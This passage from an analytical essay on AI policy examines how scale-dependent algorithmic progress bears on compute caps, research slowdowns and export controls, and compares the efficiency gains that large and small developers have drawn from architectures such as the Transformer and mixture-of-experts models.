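Tillman concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters assumed, so the case for restricting research is weaker. These conclusions follow if the threefold figure includes gains from growing budgets. But nobody has measured the rate at 10^24 FLOP, and the slower rate in Tillman's comparison comes from a budget a million times smaller.

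If developers expected a compute cap to last, they would have strong reason to search for methods that work well just below it, so progress there could be faster than in the past. They could also distil larger models trained before the cap, or improve the later stages of training. Josephson adds that algorithms which help at every scale make any compute threshold hard to define, because capabilities can grow considerably below it. For the same reason, Josephson expects export controls on chips to slow progress but not stop it.

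Scale dependence has the opposite implication for policies that slow algorithmic research while compute keeps growing. One proposal, *AI 2040*, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Tillman argues that larger budgets would make better algorithms too obvious to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a poor version tried in 2026 might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version.

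Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency growth itself. At the central estimate, reducing r to 1 would mean slowing growth from about 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year. At the top of the 95% interval, r would have to fall by 60%. A regulator can't determine from existing data which of these cuts would be needed to prevent an explosion.

### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small developers have. They base this on their reconstructed total gains, which are 3,360-fold at the typical 2023 compute budget and perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

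That contrast comes partly from the unit of measurement. In the published fits, replacing an LSTM with a Modern Transformer lowers the loss by 0.56 at 10^16 FLOP, 0.64 at 10^19 and 0.55 at 1.3 × 10^22. The improvement in loss is therefore about the same for a small developer and a large one, and the compute multiplier grows only because the LSTM's loss curve flattens as compute increases.

Equal falls in loss may not be equally useful. The fall of 0.56 removes 17% of the small model's reducible loss, while the fall of 0.55 removes 42% of the large model's. But small developers can now reach results that used to require a large budget.

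Some improvements, such as strict filtering of web text, help most when compute is scarce and so favour small developers. Other methods favour large runs, but their gains grow much less with compute when the reference is a recent model. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain of a sparse mixture-of-experts design over a dense Transformer is only about 2.5 times as large at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^18.
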